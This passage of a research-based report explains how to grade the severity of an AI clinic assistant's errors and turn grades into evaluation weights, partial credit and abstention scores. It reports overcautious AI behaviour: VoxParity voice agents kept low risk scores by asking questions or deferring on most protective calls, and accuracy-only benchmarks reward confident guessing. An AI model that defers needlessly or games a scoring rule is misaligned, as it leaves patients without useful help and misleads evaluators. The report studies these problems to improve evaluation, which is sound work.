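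The index grades actual harm, which depends partly on luck. A tenfold overdose is in category B if a pharmacist catches it and can be in category I if nobody does. The index suits a hospital recording what happened, but a team writing a specification has no outcomes yet, and a lucky outcome shouldn't make a dangerous draft acceptable. Researchers adapt the index by grading potential harm. In *Incidence and Severity of Prescribing Errors in Parenteral Nutrition for Pediatric Inpatients*, three senior newborn-care specialists graded each prescribing error as if it had reached the patient, which ruled out categories A and B. *Drug-related problems and their predictors in pediatric community-acquired infections* reduces the index to minor, moderate and severe potential harm, much like the clinic's three classes.

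Ratings of potential harm are limited by what the rater can imagine, so once the assistant is in use, the clinic should also record what actually happens to patients. If patients keep going to hospital because of an error the doctors classed as minor, the classification is wrong.

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, used a scale of potential harm to evaluate language models' medical advice. They based 100 cases on questions that primary-care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists, and added ten variants of each. For the 100 cases, they listed 4,249 actions a doctor might take, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Three physicians independently rated each action from 1 to 9. Ratings of 7, 8 and 9 are for actions a doctor should take, where leaving them out risks mild, moderate and severe harm respectively. Ratings of 3, 2 and 1 are for actions a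 doctor should not take, with the same three levels of harm if they do. Actions rated 4 to 6 are uncertain and have no harm class. A language model then checked each system's written advice against the list.

The advice contained an error with the potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. An adviser who never recommended anything would have risked severe harm in 37%. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, so a reviewer who only looked for mistakes in what the systems wrote would have missed most of these errors. The share of omissions may be somewhat high, because the strict automated grader often counted advice as missing when a system had only implied it. The harm percentages also come from selected cases that had puzzled a primary-care doctor, and Wu and colleagues warn against reading them as rates of harm in real clinics.

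Omissions are easy to leave off a list of errors because there is no text to mark as wrong. The NCC MERP index addresses this in a footnote stating that an error of omission does reach the patient. *IatroBench* (2026) scores the harm from omissions separately, from 0 to 4. In one of its scenarios about reducing harm, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.2 over five attempts and Claude Opus averaged 0.

Needless escalation is the opposite mistake. In Wu and colleagues' example of a simple urinary infection, sending the patient to an emergency room counts as inappropriate. They graded only medical harm to the patient and ignored costs to the health system. The invented clinic also considers that someone else may be waiting for the ambulance, so it treats breaking its criterion against false alarms as a major error rather than a minor one.

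### Severity, frequency and detection

Engineers use failure mode and effects analysis to list errors and decide which to deal with first. A failure mode is one way a process can go wrong. For each one, the team describes the effect and gives three ratings, usually from 1 to 10. Severity is how bad the effect is, occurrence is how often the failure is likely to happen, and detection is how likely it is to go unnoticed, with 10 meaning that almost nobody would notice in time. Traditionally, the team multiplies the three ratings to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000, and starts with the failure mode that has the highest number.

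The listing is useful, but the multiplication can mislead. Here are two failure modes with invented ratings for the clinic:

| Failure mode | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses an emergency | 10 | 2 | 4 | 80 |
| Writes in a curt tone | 2 | 9 | 5 | 90 |

By these scores, the developers should work on the assistant's manners first. That ranking is not worth much, because it depends on which numbers the team chose as labels. The ratings are ordinal, meaning that they only put things in order. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 2, but nobody has established that it is five times worse. If the team had labelled its top severity level 12 instead of 10, the order of the levels and everything about the clinic would be the same, but the missed emergency would score 96 and come first.

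It is safer to keep the ratings apart. In *A cost–benefit analysis of hospital-wide medication reviews*, pharmacists graded each problem on the NCC MERP index and gave the probability of harm a separate score. The clinic can sort by severity class first, and use frequency and detection to order the errors within a class. It will also soon have something better than a guess about frequency, because the test measures it. (Adding up MQM points also treats ranks as quantities, so a team has to justify the numbers it chooses.)

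Lonkar suggests that the loss from an error may also depend on how reversible it is and how easily someone can detect it. The clinic's definitions account for reversibility by separating temporary harm from permanent harm. A phone call can correct a wrong appointment date, but it can't undo a stroke. Detection depends on the nurse as well as the error, so the doctors grade each error as if she had approved it and note separately how hard it is to spot. If they lowered missed emergencies to "major" because she usually catches them, the grade would be wrong on days when she was rushed, and always wrong if the clinic later stopped checking drafts. Wu and colleagues point out that an incomplete answer from a trusted system looks the same as a complete one, so it makes sense for the nurse to look closely for omissions.

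### How well raters agree on severity

Raters agree only moderately about severity unless they have trained together. Several of the medical studies measure agreement with kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. In *Interrater agreement with a standard scheme for classifying medication errors* (2007), 101 people sorted 27 medication scenarios with the NCC MERP index, and kappa was 0.61. Merging the nine categories into six raised it to 0.74, although the margins of error overlap. Giving some participants a paper or computer flowchart made no difference. *Development and evaluation of the pharmacist intervention evaluation (PIE) system* found a kappa of 0.42 for severity but 0.86 for whether a problem had been resolved. It attributes the difference to the judgement pharmacists need to assess harm, particularly potential harm, whereas resolution is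 closer to a plain fact.

Professional translation reviewers also often disagree about how serious errors are. Almaghout and colleagues compared professionals who had marked the same passages, measuring agreement with the F1 score, on which 1 is a perfect match. The score was 0.45 for major errors, 0.33 for minor errors and 0.10 for the judgement that a passage had no errors. Reviewers also differ in strictness. Among the six who marked Freitag and colleagues' Chinese-to-English translations, the harshest gave an average of 6.27 penalty points per segment and the most lenient gave 3.50, on similar workloads. Still, *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) notes that reviewers agreed significantly more under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) than under methods that ask for one overall mark.

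Wu and colleagues report that their physicians agreed on 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate actions, but counted three ratings as agreement if they fell within a three-point range. Ratings of 7, 8 and 9 therefore count as agreement, even though one physician has called the omission mild, another moderate and the third severe. This makes the figure weak evidence that the physicians agreed about how much harm an error would cause, although it is good evidence that they agreed about what a doctor should do.

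Training seems to help more than flowcharts. For *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system*, pharmacists classified the same patient records and then met to discuss their differences. Their agreement on severity (kappa) was at least 0.76 before they started working independently, and 1.0 when the researchers checked again a year later. The clinic's doctors can do the same with a few dozen errors, adding a boundary example to the table whenever they disagree because of the wording. The evidence on merging categories isn't conclusive, but it is also a reason to keep three classes until the doctors find an important difference that three classes don't capture.

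Some disagreements will remain, and the clinic needs a rule for them. Wu and colleagues called an error severe only if all three physicians did, and otherwise moved it down a class. Their count of severe errors is therefore unlikely to be exaggerated, which suits a study that compares systems. But an error can count as moderate even when two of the three physicians think it could do severe harm. The clinic is deciding whether to let the assistant write to patients, so it treats an error as critical if either doctor calls it critical, unless that doctor is persuaded otherwise.

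## Turning severity into weights

The doctors at the invented clinic agree that a missed emergency is worse than a curt reply, but they haven't said how many curt replies would be as bad as one missed emergency. They need to decide this to compare an assistant that makes a few dangerous errors with one that makes many harmless ones. They can express their answer by giving each error a weight, which is a number for how much it counts. A system's loss is the sum of the weights of all its errors.

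### From costs to a decision threshold

A cost matrix lists what each decision costs in each situation. The simplest one has two decisions and two situations. Suppose the doctors consider a missed emergency 20 times as bad as a false alarm:

| Draft | No emergency | Emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the patient to call an ambulance | 1 | 0 |
| Does not | 0 | 20 |

The unit of cost here is one false alarm. Costs can be something other than money, such as wasted time or the severity of an illness (Elkan, 2001, *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*).

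When a message arrives, nobody knows for certain which column applies. The expected loss of a decision is the average of its costs, in which each situation counts in proportion to its probability. Let p be the probability of an emergency, C_FP the cost of a false positive (a needless ambulance) and C_FN the cost of a false negative (a missed emergency). If correct decisions cost nothing, the expected losses are:

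- Tell the patient to call: (1 − p) × C_FP
- Do not: p × C_FN

Telling the patient to call is better when (1 − p) × C_FP is less than p × C_FN, which rearranges to:

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

With weights of 1 and 20, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%. The draft should therefore tell a patient to call an ambulance even if there is a 95% chance that nothing is seriously wrong. Elkan's example is a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is probably legitimate.

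If both kinds of error are equally severe, the threshold is one half and the loss counts errors, as accuracy does. Many researchers rely on accuracy. For *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common measure for yes-or-no classifiers at two of the conferences.

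The threshold is reliable only if the probabilities are accurate. Among patients to whom the assistant assigns a 5% chance of an emergency, about one in 20 should have one. Elkan found that adding or removing training examples to make a system more cautious has little effect with standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods, and recommends training on the data as they are and then applying the threshold to the probabilities.

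Correct decisions aren't free, because an ambulance costs money even when the patient needs it. Their cost can still be set to zero as long as the cost of each error is the extra cost over the right decision for the same patient. Elkan shows how this can go wrong in a dataset of German loan applicants, where the published matrix has a cost of 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 for a correct decision. But when the bank refuses an applicant, it has the same money whether or not he would have repaid, so the two entries for refusal should be equal. Suppose a bank makes each of the four possible decisions once. It earns 1 and loses 5, which leaves it 8 worse off than a bank that lends to four people who all repay, but the difference according to the matrix is only 6. This mistake doesn't change which applicants the bank should refuse, or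 which of two systems does better on the same applicants. It matters when someone compares totals from groups with different shares of defaulters, as the clinic would if it compared its losses in winter and summer.

A fixed cost ratio also gives every false alarm the same weight, however many there are. Of the clinic's 1,000 old messages, 5% are urgent, which is slightly above the threshold. An assistant that couldn't read the messages and knew only that figure would minimise its expected loss by telling all 1,000 patients to call an ambulance. No doctor would want that, because the 950 needless calls would delay ambulances for people who need them. The ratio is therefore reasonable only when the number of false alarms is modest.

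### Net benefit and decision curves

Vickers and Elkin introduced decision curve analysis in 2006 to judge whether acting on a model's predictions does more good than harm. It rests on a quantity called net benefit. If n is the number of cases and t is the threshold:

Net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

The last factor equals C_FP / C_FN, or 1/20 for the clinic. Each emergency the assistant finds earns one point, and each false alarm loses a twentieth of a point. In the clinic's test of urgent messages, the assistant found 40 of the 50 emergencies and raised 20 false alarms. Its net benefit is 0.040 − 0.020/20 = 0.039, which is as good as finding 39 emergencies in 1,000 messages with no false alarms. Telling nobody to call an ambulance has a net benefit of 0, and telling everybody has 0.050 − 0.950/20 = 0.0025.

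A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds, alongside the net benefit of acting on everyone and of acting on no one. People who disagree about the cost ratio can each find the result for their own ratio. The clinic's assistant beats both simple policies at any ratio from 1 to 93. Above 93, the 10 emergencies it misses outweigh the 930 false alarms it avoids, and the clinic would do better to treat every message as urgent.

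Other measures can leave a doctor unable to decide which model to use, or whether to use one at all. *Decision curve analysis*, a paper on confidence intervals for net benefit, gives the example of two models that predict prostate cancer. One was better at ranking patients by risk, but its probabilities were somewhat off.

In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) reviewed 32 performance measures for STRATOS, an international group that writes guidance on statistical methods. They consider it essential to report a measure of clinical utility, such as net benefit with a decision curve. They also recommend reporting how well the model ranks patients, whether its probabilities match what happens, and how the probabilities are spread among people with and without the disease. A model can rank patients well and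 still be useless. For example, dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the ranking unchanged, but even a woman at extremely high risk of cancer would then fall below the threshold for surgery.

F1 is the only measure in Van Calster and colleagues' review that lacks both of the properties they look for. A model with the correct probabilities doesn't necessarily get the best F1 score, and F1 is not a purely statistical measure, yet it doesn't properly account for the severity of errors. They also want the threshold to be chosen on medical grounds, not by searching for the value that gives the best statistic.

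### Two systems, two winners

Net benefit suits a single yes-or-no decision, but a drafted reply can contain many kinds of error. The clinic therefore gives each severity class a weight and adds up the weights of the errors it finds. Suppose the clinic tests two versions of the assistant on 1,000 messages and counts only the worst error in each reply. A reply that is curt and also misses an emergency then counts once, as critical.

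| System | Correct | Minor | Major | Critical | Loss with weights 1, 5, 25 | Loss with weights 1, 5, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 80 | 18 | 2 | 220 | 190 |
| B | 860 | 125 | 15 | 0 | 200 | 200 |

A is more accurate, at 90% against 86%. With weights of 1, 5 and 25, the default penalty points in MQM, B has the lower loss. If the critical weight is only 10, A has the lower loss. For a critical weight of w, A's loss is 170 + 2w and B's is 200, so the two systems tie at w = 15. The test results are the same in both columns, so the choice of system depends on whether the doctors consider a critical error more or less serious than 15 minor ones.

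Large weights also make the result depend on very few replies. If one of B's correct replies had instead missed an emergency, B's loss would have been 225 and A would have won. When two equally dangerous systems make two critical errors between them, both errors come from the same system half the time by chance alone.

### Where the numbers come from

Measured costs are the least controversial source of weights. The clinic can time how long a nurse takes to fix a curt draft and find out what a needless ambulance costs. Such costs can vary from case to case, as in Elkan's example of card payments. The bank loses the full amount if it approves a fraudulent payment and earns 2% of the amount if it approves a legitimate one. Refusing a payment costs $20 in annoyance if the payment was legitimate and is worth $20 if it was fraudulent. On these figures, the bank should refuse a $1,000 payment when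 the probability of fraud exceeds about 4%, but a $50 payment only when it exceeds 23%.

The size of the payment is known, but the $20 is a guess. Finance and operations staff are the right people to ask about measured costs. Using those costs as weights assumes that the harms that matter are the ones with a price, which is closer to the truth in a bank than in a clinic. Lonkar would express severity in money only where evidence supports the figures, and would otherwise report severity classes and error frequencies.

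For harms without a price, a team can ask experts what trade they would accept, such as how many needless ambulances they would send to reach one patient who needs one. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that helps surgeons choose between conservative and advanced surgery for an ovarian tumour. Doctors often use a 10% risk of malignancy as the threshold for advanced surgery, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumour. But in discussions with clinicians from different countries, the thresholds ranged from 5% to 40%. At 5% they would accept 19 unnecessary operations for each necessary one, and at 40% only 1.5, a difference of nearly 13 times for the same decision.

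Trade-off questions rely on the assumptions that people can put a number on the trade and that the number is the same for 100 patients as for one. The clinic should ask people who know both kinds of harm. *Decision curve analysis revisited* describes the ratio as subjective and says it is likely to vary between patients and between clinicians, so the clinic should ask patients too. It might also ask the ambulance service, which has to respond to the false alarms.

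The answers may not match the weights. The clinic classes a false alarm as major, with a weight of 5, and a missed emergency as critical, with a weight of 25. This makes a missed emergency five times as bad as a false alarm, but the doctors said it was 20 times as bad. If they meant that, and a major error keeps its weight of 5, the critical weight should be 100.

A doctor who can't name a number may still be able to choose between two sets of results. If she prefers B to A, and thinks a major error is as bad as five minor ones, her weight for a critical error must be above 15. More choices narrow it down. Suppose the weight lies somewhere between 5 and 85. The clinic first asks her whether one critical error is worse than 45 minor ones, the midpoint of that range. Each answer halves the range, so after four answers it is 5 wide.

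Hiranandani, Narasimhan, Koyejo and colleagues developed this idea into metric elicitation, in which an algorithm chooses the pairs and works out a formula that fits the person's choices. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (2018) proves that the method needs few questions for yes-or-no classifiers. The method can recover a weighted sum of the outcomes, or a ratio of two such sums, as in F1.

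There is less evidence about how well this works with real people. *Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond* (2020) describes a preliminary study with ten people, done partly to test whether such choices can reveal a person's preferences. *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and its Applications* (2022) explains how to check the result. After the algorithm settles on a formula, the person answers 15 more questions without knowing that the search is over, and the researchers count how often the formula predicts the answer. The ten subjects were between 25 and 28 years old, and only two reported any knowledge of health care, so the study provides little evidence about doctors.

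Metric elicitation assumes that a person's preferences fit the kind of formula the algorithm searches for, and that those preferences stay the same during questioning. The second assumption is doubtful because people often revise their criteria while grading. The people to question are those who will be accountable for the decision, and questioning them one at a time lets the clinic see how much their preferences differ.

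Many rubrics have weights that nobody has explained. *GAPS* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) criticises HealthBench, OpenAI's health benchmark, because people wrote and weighted its criteria "without a transparent rationale". The criteria in *GAPS* all come from clinical guidelines, which is a good reason to include them but doesn't justify their weights. A guideline can establish that a drug is dangerous for a patient, but not how many missing details would be as bad as recommending it. The penalties in *GAPS* rise with severity, but the paper doesn't justify the size of the steps.

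The clinic should write a reason next to each weight. Lonkar also wants teams to set the weights with the people responsible for the risk and fix them before anyone sees the test results. Otherwise, in the example of A and B, someone who has seen the counts and prefers A only has to argue for a critical weight of 14.

### Testing whether the weights matter

Before arguing over a weight, a team can check whether it would change the decision. If a major error has weight m and a critical error has weight w, B beats A whenever 3m + 2w is more than 45. If doctors think a major error is more than nine times as bad as a minor one, and a critical error is at least as bad as a major one, B wins and they don't need to settle the exact critical weight.

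Mangla (2026), in *Almost Human, Except When It Matters*, ran a larger check of this kind on 28 voice agents. The paper introduces VoxParity, a test built on phone calls in which the sound can change what the agent should do. In one call, a medical monitor beeps in the background as a customer agrees to have their utility service disconnected. An agent that follows only the words will schedule the disconnection, although the rules require it to put a hold on the account.

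Mangla's risk score multiplies two weights. One depends on what is at stake, from 1 for poor service to 10 for life and safety. The other depends on what the agent did:

| What the agent did | Weight |
|---|---|
| Carried out the routine request when the caller needed protection | 1.0 |
| Did nothing, or took the wrong protective step | 0.5 |
| Took a protective action on an ordinary call | 0.2 |
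| Asked a question or handed the call to someone else | 0.1 |

When Mangla replaced the original weights for the stakes, 10, 5, 4, 2 and 1, with 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, the ranking of the systems did not change. This may be because the agents behaved much the same whatever the stakes. After recognising a sound that called for protection, they acted on it in 40% of life-and-safety calls and 40% of the others. Changing the weights can change a ranking only if the systems make different mixes of errors, as A and B do.

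The penalty for deferring mattered more. The middle of the ranking changed when Mangla counted only the cases where an agent wrongly carried out the routine request, or when the penalty for deferring was raised to half that for an error. Ranking the systems by risk also gave quite a different order from ranking them by accuracy. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.48.

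Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni and Qwen3.8-Omni both had a risk score of 9.0, among the lowest in the test, but on calls where the sound mattered, Qwen3.8-Omni earned 56% of the available credit and Nemotron only 16%. Nemotron kept its risk low by asking a question in 73% of the calls that needed protection.

These results come from one set of calls and one author's weights, so the clinic can't assume that its own severity weights matter as little. But it has the same problem with overcautious replies. An assistant that answered every message with "A nurse will contact you" might make few dangerous errors, but it would save nobody any time. The doctors should decide how heavily to penalize such a reply before they debate whether a critical error counts 25 or 100.

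The clinic should also publish the plain counts so that other people can apply their own weights. Mangla's main finding about errors, which doesn't depend on weights, is that each of the 28 agents carried out routine requests on calls that needed protection more often than it overreacted on ordinary calls.

### Harms that may not share a scale

All these methods assume that every harm can be measured on a single scale. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues discuss multiplying the penalty for one type of error by a factor, and point out that assuming a valid factor exists is itself a moral judgement. This assumption implies that someone can weigh a patient's death against the efficiency of a health service, which some people reject.

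Herlitz (2025), in *Effectiveness analysis and value incommensurability*, argues that some costs and benefits are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better than the other and they aren't equally good. This is different from not knowing the right weight. If sending 20 ambulances needlessly were exactly as bad as missing one emergency, then sending 19 would clearly be better. But a doctor who can't choose between the two at 20 will probably find the choice just as hard at 19. Herlitz considers measuring such harms on several scales, or keeping one scale and accepting that it misrepresents them, and finds problems with both.

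The clinic still has to choose between A and B, even if it refuses to set weights. One option is to use a range of weights. Flores and colleagues propose a score for yes-or-no classifiers that averages the loss over only the weight ratios experts find plausible. The average is convenient to report, but good results at one end of the range can offset bad ones at the other, so it is safer to look at the whole range first.

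The clinic has two candidates for its critical weight, 25 from MQM and 100 from the doctors' own trade-off. Between those weights, B's loss stays at 200 while A's rises from 220 to 370, so the doctors can choose B without agreeing on a number. If the range had started at 10, the choice would have depended on the exact weight, because A has the lower loss below 15. Using a range reduces the need for precision, but it still puts all the harms on one scale, so it won't satisfy someone who thinks no such scale exists.

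Strict priority avoids the common scale, so nobody has to decide how many curt replies are as bad as a death. The clinic would compare critical errors first, then major errors if the systems tied, then minor ones. Chen and colleagues apply a similar rule to single answers, where one critical error reduces the score to zero. But over 1,000 replies, a system with 1,000 major errors and no critical ones would beat a system whose only error was critical, and few doctors would choose the winner. The clinic doesn't give emergencies strict priority in its own hours either, since it closes on some days although staying open would probably catch an occasional emergency.

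Strict priority also makes the choice depend on the rarest errors, whose counts are most affected by chance. B would win because of two replies in 1,000. The invented clinic therefore adopts a milder version. It sets a gate, which is a limit on critical errors that a system must meet whatever its other results, and uses weights only to compare the systems that pass.

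## Giving credit for partly correct, uncertain and withheld answers

When the clinic compared systems A and B, it put each reply into a single class according to its worst error. But a reply can also answer two of a patient's three questions, give an answer that is only probably right, or leave the matter to a nurse. The clinic needs to decide how much credit to give in each case.

### Four ways to score one reply

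Suppose a patient of the invented clinic asks how much of a new tablet to take, how to take it, and when to come in for a blood test. The assistant drafts this:

> Take one 5 mg tablet every morning with food. You can come in for your blood test on Saturday.

The dose and the advice about food are right, but the clinic is closed on Saturdays. The doctors' rubric gives 5 points for the dose, 3 for explaining how to take the tablet and 2 for the day of the blood test.

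| Method | Score for this draft | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Fail | Decisions with two outcomes, such as whether the nurse can send the draft unchanged |
| Points per criterion | 8 out of 10 | Finding out what went wrong |
| Overall grade | 4 out of 5, from a nurse who would change only the day | Qualities that are hard to split up, such as tone |
| Distance from a reference answer | Not useful here | Quantities for which a near miss is better than a wide one |

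Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026), in *ExecRubrics*, give the usual formula for points per criterion:

Score = points for all the criteria that the output meets / total of the positive points

A criterion that describes a fault has negative points, which reduce the points earned but not the total available. If the clinic took off 4 points for naming a drug the patient is allergic to, a reply that did this but got everything else right would score 6/10.

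Changing the grading method can change how strict a grader is. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) finds that language models tended to mark essays lower than human raters did, especially when they graded separate traits instead of the whole essay. A lower score after a team moves from overall grades to points therefore doesn't by itself show that the system has got worse.

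Giving partial credit by distance from a reference answer works for quantities such as a predicted waiting time, where an error of one day is better than an error of five. It works badly for text. Changing "5 mg" to "50 mg" adds only one character, so if distance is measured in changed characters, a tenfold overdose gets more credit than a correct answer in different words.

### When partial credit misleads

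Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several parts. It gives the example of a customer-support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer's identity but fails to process the refund. This agent is better than one that fails immediately, but a developer would miss the difference if both were scored only as failures.

A system can earn partial credit without finishing its task. Suppose a clinic tests two versions of an assistant that renews prescriptions in five steps, each worth equal credit. The first version completes all five steps for 60% of patients and none for the rest. The second completes three steps for every patient and then stops. Both score 60%, but the second version has not renewed a single prescription. If one of its three steps is to cancel the old prescription, its patients are worse off than if it had done nothing.

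How much credit a partly correct answer deserves depends on whether someone will correct it before it is used. The nurse can correct "Saturday" in a few seconds, so 8 out of 10 is a reasonable score for the draft above. If the assistant wrote directly to patients, that score would be too high, because this patient would arrive to find the clinic closed. The clinic therefore uses partial credit to find the step that goes wrong, and the share of jobs completed correctly to judge whether the assistant is useful.

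### Criteria that depend on one another

Suppose a second draft gives the right day for the blood test and explains clearly how to take the tablet, but says 50 mg instead of 5 mg. It loses 5 points for the dose and keeps the other 5. Three of the points it keeps are for the clear explanation, which may make the patient more likely to follow the advice and take an overdose.

False credit propagation means counting points when the condition that makes them meaningful is absent (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*). It can happen even if the grader judges every criterion correctly, because the points are added up as if they were independent. It affects penalties too. For example, a rubric might deduct points for leaving out a warning about uncertainty, which makes sense for medical advice but not for a reply about opening hours.

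Their remedy is a graph with an arrow from each criterion to any others that depend on it. There are three kinds of arrow, each with a retention factor, which is the share of the dependent criterion's credit that survives if the condition fails:

- A weak prerequisite has a factor of 0.6.
- A strong prerequisite has a factor of 0.2.
- An activation condition, which determines whether the other criterion applies at all, has a factor of 0.

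If the dose is a strong prerequisite for the explanation, the second draft keeps 0.6 of its 3 points for explaining, and its total falls from 5 to 2.6. A hard gate would remove all 3 points and leave it with 2.

The graders in this method give probabilities, so the full formula allows for doubt. If P is the probability that the condition holds and λ is the retention factor, then:

Adjusted score = criterion's own score × (P + (1 − P) × λ)

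A criterion with several conditions gets one such bracket for each condition. Suppose the grader gives the explanation 0.9 but is unsure about the dose. If P rises from 0.45 to 0.55, the credit for the explanation rises from 0 to 2.7 points under a hard gate with a cut-off of 0.5, but only from 1.5 to 1.7 under the formula. A small change in the grader's opinion therefore has a small effect on the formula's score.

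Lv and colleagues had a language model draw the graphs from the questions and rubrics before it saw any answers. They then trained two small models with each way of adding up the points, keeping the graders and training data the same. The table gives average scores on three benchmarks covering medicine, writing and law.

| Way of adding up | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
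| Plain sum, with the conditions written into the criteria | 69.9 | 70.4 |
| Hard gates | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Retention factors | 72.6 | 73.9 |

The gain persisted when the researchers scored the medical answers with HealthBench's official set-up, where retention factors beat the plain sum by 61.5 to 55.2, so the choice of evaluation model does not fully explain it. In blind comparisons of 250 pairs of answers, people preferred the model trained with retention factors in 72.9% of the cases where they had a preference. Rewiring the arrows at random removed the benefit, which suggests that the particular dependencies mattered.

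Retention factors also reduce some of the credit that an answer deserves. On 300 human-labelled cases, the method cut the average undeserved credit or penalty from 0.082 to 0.010 of the available points, but kept only 65% of the legitimate credit, compared with 23% for hard gates. People who checked 180 arrows found 92% valid, but they didn't look for arrows that the model had failed to draw. The method also can't represent alternatives, such as a rubric that accepts either of two treatments.

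Dhole and colleagues handle alternatives and exceptions by turning a rubric into a short computer program. If a patient mentions a penicillin allergy, for example, the program can give credit for other antibiotics and deduct points for suggesting amoxicillin without a caution. In their tests, the best programs picked the better of two answers more often than a language model with a written rubric did, but only by 53% to 52% on medical questions. Each criterion also had its own function, and the scores were simply added, so the tests provide little evidence about whether handling dependencies between criteria helps.

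The second row of the table is probably the most useful for the clinic. Writing the conditions into the criteria brought just over half of the total gain and needs no graph or formula. The doctors change their criterion to "Explains how to take the tablet; no credit if the dose is wrong".

### Scoring "I don't know"

Sometimes the assistant could decline to answer and pass the question to a nurse. Under right-or-wrong scoring, declining earns 0, the same as a wrong answer. Any guess that might be right has an expected score above 0, so always answering gives the highest expected score. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a blind guess earns a quarter of a point on average.

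Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, show how this can favour the less reliable system. They gave two OpenAI models SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

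o4-mini ranks first on accuracy, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but possibly less than it gave a fair answer containing invented facts.

The remedy is to make wrong answers cost something. Let a right answer earn 1, declining earn 0 and a wrong answer cost L. If p is the probability that an answer is right, the expected score for answering is:

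p − (1 − p) × L

Suppose the clinic wants an answer only when p is above some threshold t. The expected score must then be exactly 0 at p = t, so t = (1 − t) × L, which gives:

L = t / (1 − t)

The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 at a threshold of 0.5, 3 at 0.75 and 9 at 0.9. (The 2025 version misprints the penalty for 0.75 as 2.) At a threshold of 0.75, an answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it is better to answer than to decline. If the chance is 60%, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, and it is better to decline.

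A team can get the same incentives by giving t points for declining and none for a wrong answer. On that scale, as Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, points out, a system's advantage over one that always declines is:

Share of questions answered × (accuracy on those questions − t)

GPT-5-mini answered 36.8% of the questions and got 43% of those right, which is too low to meet any threshold of 0.5 or more.

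### Objections and test results

A fixed penalty is somewhat arbitrary, because the harm from a wrong answer depends on the question and on who asks it. Kalai and colleagues reply that a test should use several penalties and state the penalty in each question, so that a system can adjust to it. When they told the two OpenAI models to always give their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy had come from withholding answers rather than from a lack of knowledge.

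They concede that real users rarely state a threshold. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), an evaluation of products that answer questions from a company's documents, deducts 4 points for a wrong answer, which implies a threshold of 80%. It doesn't tell the products this, so the score reflects how they behave when a customer uses them. The clinic doesn't have to choose between the two approaches, because it can put its threshold in the assistant's standing instructions, along with its other requirements.

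Another objection is that some answers aren't simply right, wrong or declined. A reply can hedge, leave out a doubtful detail or ask the patient a question. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* accepts this but argues that three categories are at least better than two. That seems right for short factual questions, but a clinic's reply often contains several claims, and the doctors would have to apply the rule to each one.

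It is less clear that models respond properly to a stated penalty. Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and all four declined more often as the penalty rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9 they all scored below zero, which is what a program that always printed "I don't know" would have scored. It helped to have each model answer twice and decline if its two answers disagreed. This lowered Grok 4's accuracy from 49% to 36% but raised its score at a penalty of 1 from 0.02 to 0.21, so a team that looked only at accuracy would have rejected the change.

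Moon's results for smaller open models are more discouraging. At a threshold of 0.75, all 12 model versions in the main test scored worse than always declining. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average share of declined questions from 20% to 91%. But with that line included, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the share by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it. The wording affected the models' responses far more than the threshold did. Frontier models may do better, but a high rate of declining is clearly not enough to show that a system adjusts its answers to the risk. The clinic should run the same questions at two or more thresholds and check that the assistant answers fewer of them at the higher one.

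Training has had mixed results so far. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for declining to answer reduced wrong answers without badly hurting performance, particularly in larger models. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B on particular thresholds, and the model did not consistently follow thresholds it had not been trained on.

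A team can also apply the threshold outside the model. It takes the model's estimate of the probability that an answer is right, corrects that estimate using questions with known answers, and passes on the answer only if the corrected estimate is above t. Raising t then can't increase the number of answers passed on. In Moon's tests, this method beat the "I abstain" line at a threshold of 0.5. But at a threshold of 0.75, it did worse than the line when Moon made the corrections on one set of questions and applied them to another. The clinic would therefore have to correct the estimates using its own patients' messages.

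### Scoring stated confidence

Instead of declining to answer, a system can give an answer and state the probability that it is right. A team might use that probability to decide which answers people review. The Brier score measures how accurate the stated probabilities are. It is the average of (f − o)², where f is the stated probability and o is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better.

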